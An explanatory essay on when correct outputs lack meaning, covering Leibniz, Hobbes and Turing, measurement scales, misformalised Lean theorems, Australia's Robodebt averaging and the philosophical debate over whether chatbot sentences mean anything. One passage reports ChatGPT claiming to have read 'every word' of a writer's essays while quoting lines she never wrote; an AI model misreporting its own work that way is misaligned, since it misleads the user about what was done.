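# Whether Computational Outputs Can Be Correct Yet Lack Meaning

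## What it means to say that a correct output lacks meaning

A pocket calculator correctly shows 56 when someone enters 7 × 8, but it has no concept of number, and it works the same way whether the person is counting eggs, counting chairs or checking the battery. Philosophers, lawyers and critics of artificial intelligence have described outputs of this kind as correct but meaningless, though it is unclear what the outputs lack. The answer itself seems complete, since a shop assistant with seven boxes of eight eggs has 56 eggs. If something is missing, it could be in the machine, the sentence, the reader or what the reader then does, and an argument about one of these is often mistaken for an argument about another.

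### The basic terms

Calculation produces outputs from inputs by rules that apply to the form of symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. In *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), the French logician Louis Couturat quotes a 1678 letter in which the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called a calculation "nothing else than an operation on characters". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared digital computers with human computers, as clerks who did sums were then called. The clerk follows a book of rules and has no authority to depart from it, while the digital computer follows a table of instructions in its store. One of Turing's sample instructions is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and store the result. The machine holds this instruction as the string 6809430217, in which the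 last two digits specify the operation and nothing depends on what the two numbers count.

An output is correct when it meets a stated standard, and one has to name the standard because the same output can meet one and fail another. In a sample dialogue in Turing's paper, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The true sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later supposes that a machine trying to pass for a person would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The wrong sum may therefore be correct by the standard of passing for a person.

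Turing also separated errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as typing "0 = 1". An error of conclusion can arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals". Judging whether an output is true requires interpreting it, because a row of lit segments is neither true nor false on its own. Logicians call what is needed a formal interpretation, which assigns objects and relations to the symbols of a formal system and so makes its formulas true or false. An output can be correct without any interpretation only when the standard is conformity to rules. So anyone who calls an output both true and meaningless must have some other kind of meaning in mind.

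The missing meaning could be literal meaning, which is what a sentence expresses on an occasion of use, rather than what a reader may infer from it. "There are 56 eggs" gives a number of eggs, from which a baker who needs 60 may infer that she has to go elsewhere. The missing meaning could also be interpretive understanding, which is grasping what a text, act or situation signifies to the people concerned, in its context, well enough to give reasons for that reading. The German philosophers Wilhelm Dilthey and Hans-Georg Gadamer built their accounts of the humanities around this kind of understanding.

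Judgement means deciding what matters in a particular case, and answering for the decision, when no rule settles how the rules apply. Turing gave the example of traffic lights that show red and green together because of a fault. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause trouble later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such case, but he denied that this proves people are not machines, because laws of nature might describe what people do even when they have no rule to follow. The computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith later identified judgement as what calculation lacks.

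### Five claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that a correct output "lacks meaning" may be claiming any of five things. For each claim, this section gives a case where only that claim is true.

1. The result says nothing about the world. A logician invents a game of marks on paper for her own amusement and makes a legal move; she intends the move and sees exactly why the rules allow it, but the marks stand for nothing.
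2. The sentence has no content because nobody meant it. A chemist trying out a pen scribbles "salt dissolves in water", which she understands and could explain, without telling anybody anything.
3. The system that produced the output does not grasp it. The shop assistant multiplies seven by eight on the calculator and tells the customer "fifty-six", and either of them could check it by counting.
4. No person grasps why the output is right. An engineer works out a sound rule for the safe width of an arch, writes down the rule without the reasons and dies, and builders go on using it.
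5. The output misses what the matter signifies to the people concerned. An executor who knows his arithmetic splits an estate into shares of exactly equal value, and in doing so breaks up the family letters that the heirs wanted to keep together.

The scribbling chemist is the disputable case, because someone who thinks that words carry their meaning by convention will say that her sentence has content whether she meant it or not. The sentence lacks content only if content depends on a communicative intention, a speaker's intention that an audience recognise what the speaker is trying to convey. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes generated text as strings with no intrinsic meaning, open to many interpretations, and grants that the same is true of the expressions of any language. Something else must therefore distinguish a person's sentence from a program's,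 and intention is the usual candidate.

The chemist's case also resembles the logician's, since a scribble that isn't a statement isn't a statement about the world either. But to fix this, the logician would have to say what her marks stand for, while the chemist would only have to say her sentence to someone and mean it, because its words already have their usual connection with salt and water.

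Much of the confusion comes from treating these claims as interchangeable. The calculator understands nothing, but the figure on its display still has meaning, since the customer learns from it how many eggs she is buying. The calculator's lack of understanding also does not mean that nobody understands the result, or that the sale has gone wrong in some human respect. The claims are easy to confuse because the failings often occur together, for instance when a program writes a letter of refusal and sends it with nobody reading it first. They still require different evidence. Researchers can test whether a system grasps a concept by checking whether it can define, recognise, apply and reason with it consistently across cases. Finding out whether the heirs have lost something requires asking them.

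### How a language model produces text

The dispute is now largely about language models. Developers train these programs on text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A generative tool is a product that uses a language model to draft, summarise or recommend.

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. It might divide "unbelievable" into a prefix, a stem and a suffix, an example from *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that developers derive the list of tokens from a body of text before training and then leave it fixed. A string gets onto the list if it is frequent enough in that text. A tokenizer derived from English text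 will probably have "ee" and "ea" but not "aa", according to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, and the frequent strings are often not the smallest units that carry meaning. Each token has a number, and the model works with numbers from then on.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes the next steps. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that gives it a direction in a space where related concepts align. It processes all the input tokens together, so the context affects how it treats each one, and assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. It usually picks at random, either in proportion to the probabilities or from among the few most likely tokens, so the same question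 can get different answers.

The model calculates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the token wₜ given all the tokens before it. It first gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, then converts the scores by the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) gives the example of the words "The mango is", after which "ripe" and "sweet" may get high probabilities and "spaceship" a very low one. All of this is calculation in the sense defined above, with a random element added. Turing's account of digital computers already included machines with a random element, which follow instructions such as throwing a die and storing the number.

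The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) remarks that performance on this task depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further phases that most models go through. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to complete a set of tasks. Developers then refine its outputs, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores can reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. After this, the model's probabilities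 reflect both what writers were likely to put next and what the scoring rewarded.

The model itself keeps no record between exchanges. It works from a context window, a limited stretch of text that holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. To use a tool, the model generates a request in an agreed format, say for a calculation or a web search. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the window, where the model can use it to continue. When a chatbot gives 56 for 7 × 8, the figure may therefore come from the model's own probabilities or from a calculator. Developers can also train such models on images, which software typically cuts into patches and converts into vectors. Training on images is relevant to grounding, which is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world it is about.

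Writers who agree on these steps draw different conclusions from them. *The Illusion of Friendship* says that even the point at which the model stops reflects no intent or understanding. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* attributes factual knowledge and reasoning capabilities to the parameters, but warns that nothing guarantees accuracy or consistency. The mechanism alone does not show which view is right. "It only predicts the next token" describes the form of the output and the first goal of training, but not what happens inside the model to make the predictions good. A system that can do arithmetic, for example, has an advantage in predicting the last line of a worked calculation.

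### Reckoning, the mill and the imitation game

The contrast between getting an answer and understanding it is much older than computers. In the chapter "Of Reason and Science" in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", a line now treated as an early statement of the view that thinking is computation. In his account, people add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism and many syllogisms to make a demonstration, and lawyers add laws and facts to find what is right and wrong in private dealings. But Hobbes held that reckoning must begin from definitions. He considered a phrase like "round quadrangle" to be "without meaning" rather than an error.

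Hobbes was just as critical of people who take conclusions on trust. He compared them to a householder who adds up the totals on his bills without checking how the tradesmen arrived at them or what he is paying for. Such a man "does not know anything, but only believeth". His total may well be right, but he does not understand why. Hobbes also thought that reckoning had limits, and that where there is no infallible science to follow, it is folly to give up one's own natural judgement for general maxims from books.

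Leibniz was more willing to reason without attending to content at every step. He hoped for a notation, the universal characteristic, in which the sign for a complex idea would combine the signs for its parts, so that people could reason in metaphysics and ethics by applying rules to signs, as they do in algebra. A fallacy would then show up as an error in calculation, and two philosophers who disagreed would take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" Couturat asks whether the mind does not lose too much by giving way to a blind mechanism. Leibniz answered that it already does so in any long piece of reasoning. Someone thinking about a polygon with a thousand sides uses the words "side" and "equal" without going through their meanings each time, trusting that he could explain them. A geometer who stopped to spell out every definition would make hardly any progress.

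Leibniz still held that truth depends on more than signs. He read Hobbes as making truth depend on arbitrary names, and argued against him that people can choose their signs but not which arrangements of them are true, because the relations among the signs have to match the relations among the things. For example, the calculator's 7 × 8 = 56 can be written in binary, a notation Leibniz held up as a model. It becomes 111 × 1000 = 111000, which expresses the same fact in different numerals.

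Leibniz thought that no mechanism could explain a mind. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged until one could walk into it as into a mill. A visitor would find parts working on one another but nothing that explained a perception. Scholars disagree about how the argument works, and *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three earlier interpretations and argues that some of his texts need a fourth. On the simplest reading, the argument has a gap, because a visitor to a giant calculating machine would not see multiplication among the cogs either, yet the machine multiplies. The argument is about perception, so even if it succeeds, a machine's output can still be correct. Leibniz also wrote that people act from habit in three-quarters of their actions, as when they expect the sun to rise because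 it always has, and that only the astronomer judges this by reason.

Turing proposed judging machines by their answers rather than by what happens inside them. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman in another room give typed answers to an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

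The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered with the oral examination, which examiners already use to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why the sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the witness says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up.

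An examination like this gives better evidence of whether the system understands than a single correct answer can, because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last reply. It doesn't show whether people can follow a machine's proofs, or what a division of property does to a family. In 1980, John Searle disputed that it settles even whether the system understands. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters he cannot read.

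## When a correct calculation says nothing about the world

The man in Searle's room doesn't know what his characters stand for, though the people who read his answers do. In other cases, everyone knows what the symbols stand for and the calculation is correct, but the result is not a fact about the things it seems to describe. Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent quantities such as length and temperature, has an exact test for one failure of this kind.

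### Claims that survive a change of scale

A scale assigns numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Rizza (2025) describes it more formally as a structure-preserving map. For example, a longer rod must get a larger number, and if two rods laid end to end are as long as a third, their numbers must add up to the third one's. Inches and centimetres both meet these conditions, so neither is a truer measure of length. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the psychologist S. S. Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics that do not depend on which legitimate scale they choose. He sorted scales by the changes they allow, which theorists now call permissible transformations.

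| Type of scale | Permissible changes | Example | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Shirt numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Star ratings | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, weight, money | Ratios |

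In this theory, a statement about scale values is meaningful only if it stays true or stays false under any permissible change to any of the scales involved. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes this definition from the mathematician Fred Roberts, who traced it to work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1959 and by Suppes and Joseph Zinnes in 1963. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes Roberts's example, the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo, which is false in every unit of weight.

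Suppose it is 20 °C indoors and 10 °C outdoors. Dividing 20 by 10 correctly gives 2, but this doesn't mean it is twice as warm indoors. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 68 and 50, because °F = 1.8 × °C + 32, and their ratio is 1.36. The ratio depends on the scale, so it can't be a fact about the air. It changes because the conversion adds a constant, and (ax + b)/(ay + b) equals x/y only when b is zero or x and y are equal. Differences can still be compared, because the constant cancels in subtraction. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, and there the indoor temperature is only about 3.5 per cent higher.

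A statement that fails the test may only be incomplete. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, points out that anyone can make an unambiguous statement pass by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. Here the hidden constant is the reading at the freezing point of water, which is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit. If we subtract it first, the Fahrenheit ratio becomes (68 − 32)/(50 − 32) = 36/18 = 2. So the indoor temperature is twice as far above freezing as the outdoor one on either thermometer. The mistake was to conclude that it is twice as warm indoors.

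Averaging ratings raises the same problem. Three guests rate one hotel 1, 1 and 5, and three others rate a second hotel 2, 2 and 2. The first hotel has the higher mean, 2.33 against 2. But if the ratings are only ordinal, they show that a 5 is better than a 2 and a 2 better than a 1, but not by how much. On a five-point scale, relabelling 2, 3 and 4 as, say, 4, 4.3 and 4.6 keeps that order. The first hotel still has a mean of 2.33, but the second now has a mean of 4, so the ranking reverses. The second hotel has the higher median both before the change (2 against 1) and after it (4 against 1). Anyone who averages ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, and needs evidence about the guests to support that assumption.

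Scientific hypotheses can have the same fault. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes considers a hypothesis that compares people by dividing an ordinal score by their age. A 7-year-old who scores 3 has a quotient of 0.43, and a 12-year-old who scores 7 has a quotient of 0.58. Changing the score of 3 to 6 preserves the order of the scores but raises the first quotient to 0.86, which reverses the comparison.

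The American psychometrician Frederic Lord thought rules of this sort were unfair to statistics. In a 1952 memorandum, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, he complained of a popular "libel" on test scores. He attacked the doctrine with a story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician calculates the mean of the freshmen's numbers and finds it much too low for a random draw. The professor objects that football numbers only tell players apart, so nobody may add them. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

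The statistician is right because the complaint is about the numerals on the shirts. Their mean can help show whether the machine handed out low ones, whatever the numerals represent on the field. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009) defends Stevens by arguing that the test concerns the machine's bias and not the players' identities. Adams, Fagot and Robinson, in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, had already proposed a definition that can cover Lord's case, in which a statistic is appropriate relative to a statement about it if the truth of that statement survives the permissible changes. The mean of a team's shirt numbers can therefore be evidence about the machine but not about the team's ability. A list of forbidden calculations misses this distinction because it doesn't take into account what the person wanted to know.

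### What the rules leave open

Changing the scale changes the numbers but not the things measured. One can also keep the symbols and change what they stand for. *Basic Measurement Theory*, by Suppes and Zinnes, notes that the same arithmetic applies to bushels of wheat and quarts of milk.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built a formal system, the pq-system, that is small enough to show completely how a calculation can be correct without describing the world. Its three symbols are p, q and the hyphen. If x is any string of hyphens, then `xp-qx-` is an axiom, as in `--p-q---`. The only rule is that if `xpyqz` is a theorem, where x, y and z are strings of hyphens, then so is `xpy-qz-`. Applying the rule to `--p-q---` gives `--p--q----`, and applying it again gives `--p---q-----`.

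The last line reads as 2 + 3 = 5 if p means "plus" and q means "equals", and as "2 equals 3 taken from 5" if p means "equals" and q means "taken from". Every theorem is true under both readings, since x + y = z holds exactly when x = z − y does. Hofstadter also tries "horse" for p, "happy" for q and "apple" for the hyphen, which turns the theorems into gibberish. A person or machine would derive the theorems in the same way in all three cases.

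The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a much more general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It goes beyond the two sensible readings, where one might reply that little is at stake because addition and subtraction are two ways of putting the same fact. Putnam starts with any interpretation that assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each predicate. He then applies a permutation π, which reshuffles the things so that each goes to exactly one place and no place stays empty. Each name now refers to π of what it referred to before, and each predicate applies to π of the things it applied to before. The sentence "a is F" used to be true if the thing named a was in the set for F. It is now true if π of that thing is in π of that set, which is an equivalent condition. Relations work the same way, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

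For example, let π swap Rome and Paris and nothing else. "Rome" now refers to Paris, and "lies on the Tiber" now applies to Paris rather than Rome. "Rome lies on the Tiber" is still true, but it is now about Paris. So even a program that derived every truth and no falsehood would not thereby settle what its symbols stood for. The way people use thermometers limits which reassignments are permissible for a temperature scale, whereas Putnam's construction allows any reassignment that preserves truth. How ordinary words are tied to things is disputed, but a formal system gets its interpretation from whoever states one, and that person can make a mistake.

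### Verified proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians run this risk when they use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the theorem that the mathematician had in mind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that people who verify software have long known the general point, that a formal proof guarantees correctness only relative to a specification. (The checker can also be at fault. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), described a bug, since patched, that made a bogus proof show up as checked.)

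*Formal Conjectures* (2026) defines a misformalisation as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. The paper describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, hosted by Google DeepMind, in which contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations. In 48 per cent of these, the translation misrepresented the informal statement, for example by dropping a hypothesis. Another 35 per cent came from subtleties of Lean. In one of these, a contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5, but the definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. Lean gives every power above the polynomial's highest a coefficient of 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified.

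*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Only one is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which is implicit in the English statement, and is false for the empty set. The third is true but trivial, because it amounts to saying that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, and this can always be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and the report that it had passed would have no reason to suspect a problem.

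How common such errors are depends heavily on who has checked the statements. In a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap*, a leading translation program changed the meaning in 19 per cent of its formalisations of graduate-level analysis. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a project called FormalMATH, whose check on meaning rejected 60.7 per cent of syntactically valid Lean statements. Human reviewers check every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, but an audit of 100 of its statements still found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of those were slight shifts that left a problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only these last three might have let someone claim a success without solving the intended problem.

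Mathematicians met a subtler case in November 2025, when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 from a list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects those questions, commented in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two obscure 1997 collections, and its proof did not appear to resolve the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. If Erdős had, the proof would be correct by the kernel's standard and match the printed problem, but it would not answer the question he meant to ask.

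*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean can accept a theorem about a number that doesn't exist. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But the Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation into Lean that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean then accepts the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

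The same paper examines the proof that OpenAI announced in 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI proved in Lean a statement that *Formal Conjectures* already contained, with only technical adaptations, so other people had chosen beforehand what to prove. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but dispute that it also checks the written proof. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They argue that Lean's acceptance of the code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Their objection is separate from whether anyone can follow either version.

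Bastounis and colleagues also report that Meta tried to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who went through them, could not find one without a fatal error. The paper then proves that no program can decide in every case whether a definition like that of n refers to anything. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't establish how often a good one would make mistakes on ordinary mathematics. For now, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every claimed solution of an open problem by hand. They also run automated provers over the collection, partly because an unexpected proof or disproof often reveals a misformalised statement.

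### An average that fits no fortnight

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials used correct arithmetic to bill people for debts that were often wrong. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the income recipients had reported with what their employers had told the tax office, and asked recipients to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't account for the gap, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review, according to the inquiry's report, as reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The averaging period was often the employment period the employer had entered. The department then compared each fortnight's share with the amount a recipient could earn before benefits went down.

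Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then earned nothing and received benefits in the second half. If her employer's record covers the whole year, dividing 26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The division is right, but she didn't earn A$1,000 in any fortnight. Her thirteen truthful reports of no income now look like an attempt to hide A$13,000.

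Her average passes the test from measurement theory, because money has a true zero and converting dollars to cents does not change the amount. The average is accurate for the year, but she did not earn that amount in any fortnight, and her benefits depended on what she earned in each one. The scheme was closer to a misformalised theorem than to the ratio of two temperatures, since officials had correctly calculated something other than what the law required.

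The average would have been accurate for anyone with steady wages. Peter Whiteford, an Australian social policy researcher who analysed the data for the inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that the method in effect assumed stable earnings across the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without regular full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

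The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" when used without other evidence. The Federal Court had found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. This figure comes from the government that set up the inquiry, which had replaced the government that ran the scheme.

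Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could have done by hand. The system used no language model or other generative tool.

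## What gives a generated sentence its meaning

Whoever designs a formal system can stipulate what its symbols stand for, but nobody does this for the words in a chatbot's answer. If a user asks for the capital of Spain and the chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most people would call the answer true, which assumes that it means something. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) borrow this example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever and ask only whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning, not whether Claude itself means anything by it.

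Ambiguous sentences are a good test of the competing theories, because each theory has to explain which meaning the output has, or why it has none. Suppose a woman learning French asks a chatbot for a sentence to translate and gets "A bat is stuck in the window." She can translate "bat" as *chauve-souris* (the animal) or *batte* (the kind used in cricket). If the sentence has one definite meaning, only one of these translations is right.

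### The argument from intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that generated sentences have no literal meaning. If they are right, neither translation is correct. Their premises are that a sentence has a literal meaning on an occasion only if its producer has suitable communicative intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

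To support the premise about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to take it the other way.

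Intentions also seem to matter for words that depend on context. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, and says "Malik is quite tall." This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, whose average height the paper gives as 102 to 109 cm, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Her words alone don't show which comparison she intends.

These cases show at most that a speaker's intention determines which of a word's existing meanings applies. Someone could accept that and still think that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" requires no such intention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general argument. Any words can be interpreted in many ways, as in Putnam's reshuffling of what names refer to. Conventions give words their meanings in a real language, but conventions vary between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about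 footwear in Canadian English and can be about a car's trunk in British English. People can communicate only if they converge on one interpretation, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions she is using. So every sentence requires an intention, even one with no ambiguous words.

The intention alone is not enough. Sita cannot use "boot" to mean the back of a car when speaking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. But she doesn't have to think about conventions, which many competent speakers, such as children, could not describe. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If her thought about the animal leads her to speak, this connection counts as an implicit intention to speak about the animal.

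Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls her beliefs about the subway and suggests the F train. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and, they say, has no memories of either place. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they see nothing in its vectors that marks the data as language. They also say that the letters of "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant.

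This last claim holds only for the vector a model starts from. Stone and Stojnić explain that the model then computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it, and they cite evidence that these vectors separate a word's senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply, as they say elsewhere in their paper, that even perfectly sorted vectors are open to infinitely many interpretations. But then their case would rest on the general argument about interpretation, and how a model stores words would matter much less.

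*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that people can learn so much from generated sentences, even though the sentences are meaningless, because readers supply the meaning. Someone who finds an ant trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window" will automatically read it as being about one kind of bat, either the animal or the sports equipment, but will agree, if pressed, that the trail has no meaning. The paper calls a meaning that depends on this kind of pretence an ersatz meaning.

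An ersatz meaning can still lead to knowledge. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers, "A bat is a mammal that can fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and so learns a fact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to have learned something in much the same way, since they credit ChatGPT as the source of the average height in Malik's case.

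In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation of why readers sense a mind behind fluent text. They call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Their explanation does not settle the dispute about meaning, because a reader who wrongly attributes a sentence to a mind could still be right about what it says.

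### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful, sentences are meaningful only if their producers have communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), instead attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to ChatGPT. Stone and Stojnić think both camps accept too demanding a view of meaning. They deny that a sentence needs communicative intentions behind it to be meaningful, even when a person produces it.

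They begin with slips of the tongue. A person who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", using a word she didn't intend. In the psychological models they rely on, a concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental lexicon, and the most active entry shapes what she says. They argue that this selection, not her intention, determines which word she has used.

A word's identity depends in turn on its history. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A language model can learn to distinguish them because it makes better predictions during training if its vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" differ from those near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić conclude that when such a pattern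 in its vectors leads to an output, the model has selected a word with a history among English speakers, unlike a wave that leaves the same letters in the sand.

Next, they argue that a word has its conventional meaning even if the speaker didn't intend to use that word. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead, loses the point. She has said something false about rats, although she didn't intend to mention them. They add that the program doesn't have to take part in the conventions for its words to have meaning. People count a chess program's moves as moves, even though it isn't intentionally following the rules.

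Pronouns are harder, because dictionaries don't list who "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine this, and they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers judge that the speaker has wrongly called Reagan "her", even if the speaker immediately adds that she meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined the reference, the sentence should seem fine.

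This shows that a rule can override an intention, but not that rules always determine the meaning. For example, "Malik is quite tall" has no earlier clause to supply a comparison. Stone and Stojnić say that the account extends to context-sensitive expressions generally, but they refer to Stojnić's earlier work for a full defence.

Stone and Stojnić also think critics of chatbots have to treat the outputs as meaningful. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Calling these claims false assumes that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can keep the criticism by saying that the sentences are false on their most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome and worry that it would make much of what people say an illusion as well.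 In one of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

The slips are weaker evidence about machines than about people. The contestant and the doctor have used these words intentionally many times before, and both were trying to say something when they made their mistakes. Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions could say that this background gives their words a meaning even when a particular intention fails. The examples show that people can say what they don't mean, but not that a system without intentions can say anything. Stone and Stojnić need their further claim, that selection and causal history are enough for meaning, to show that.

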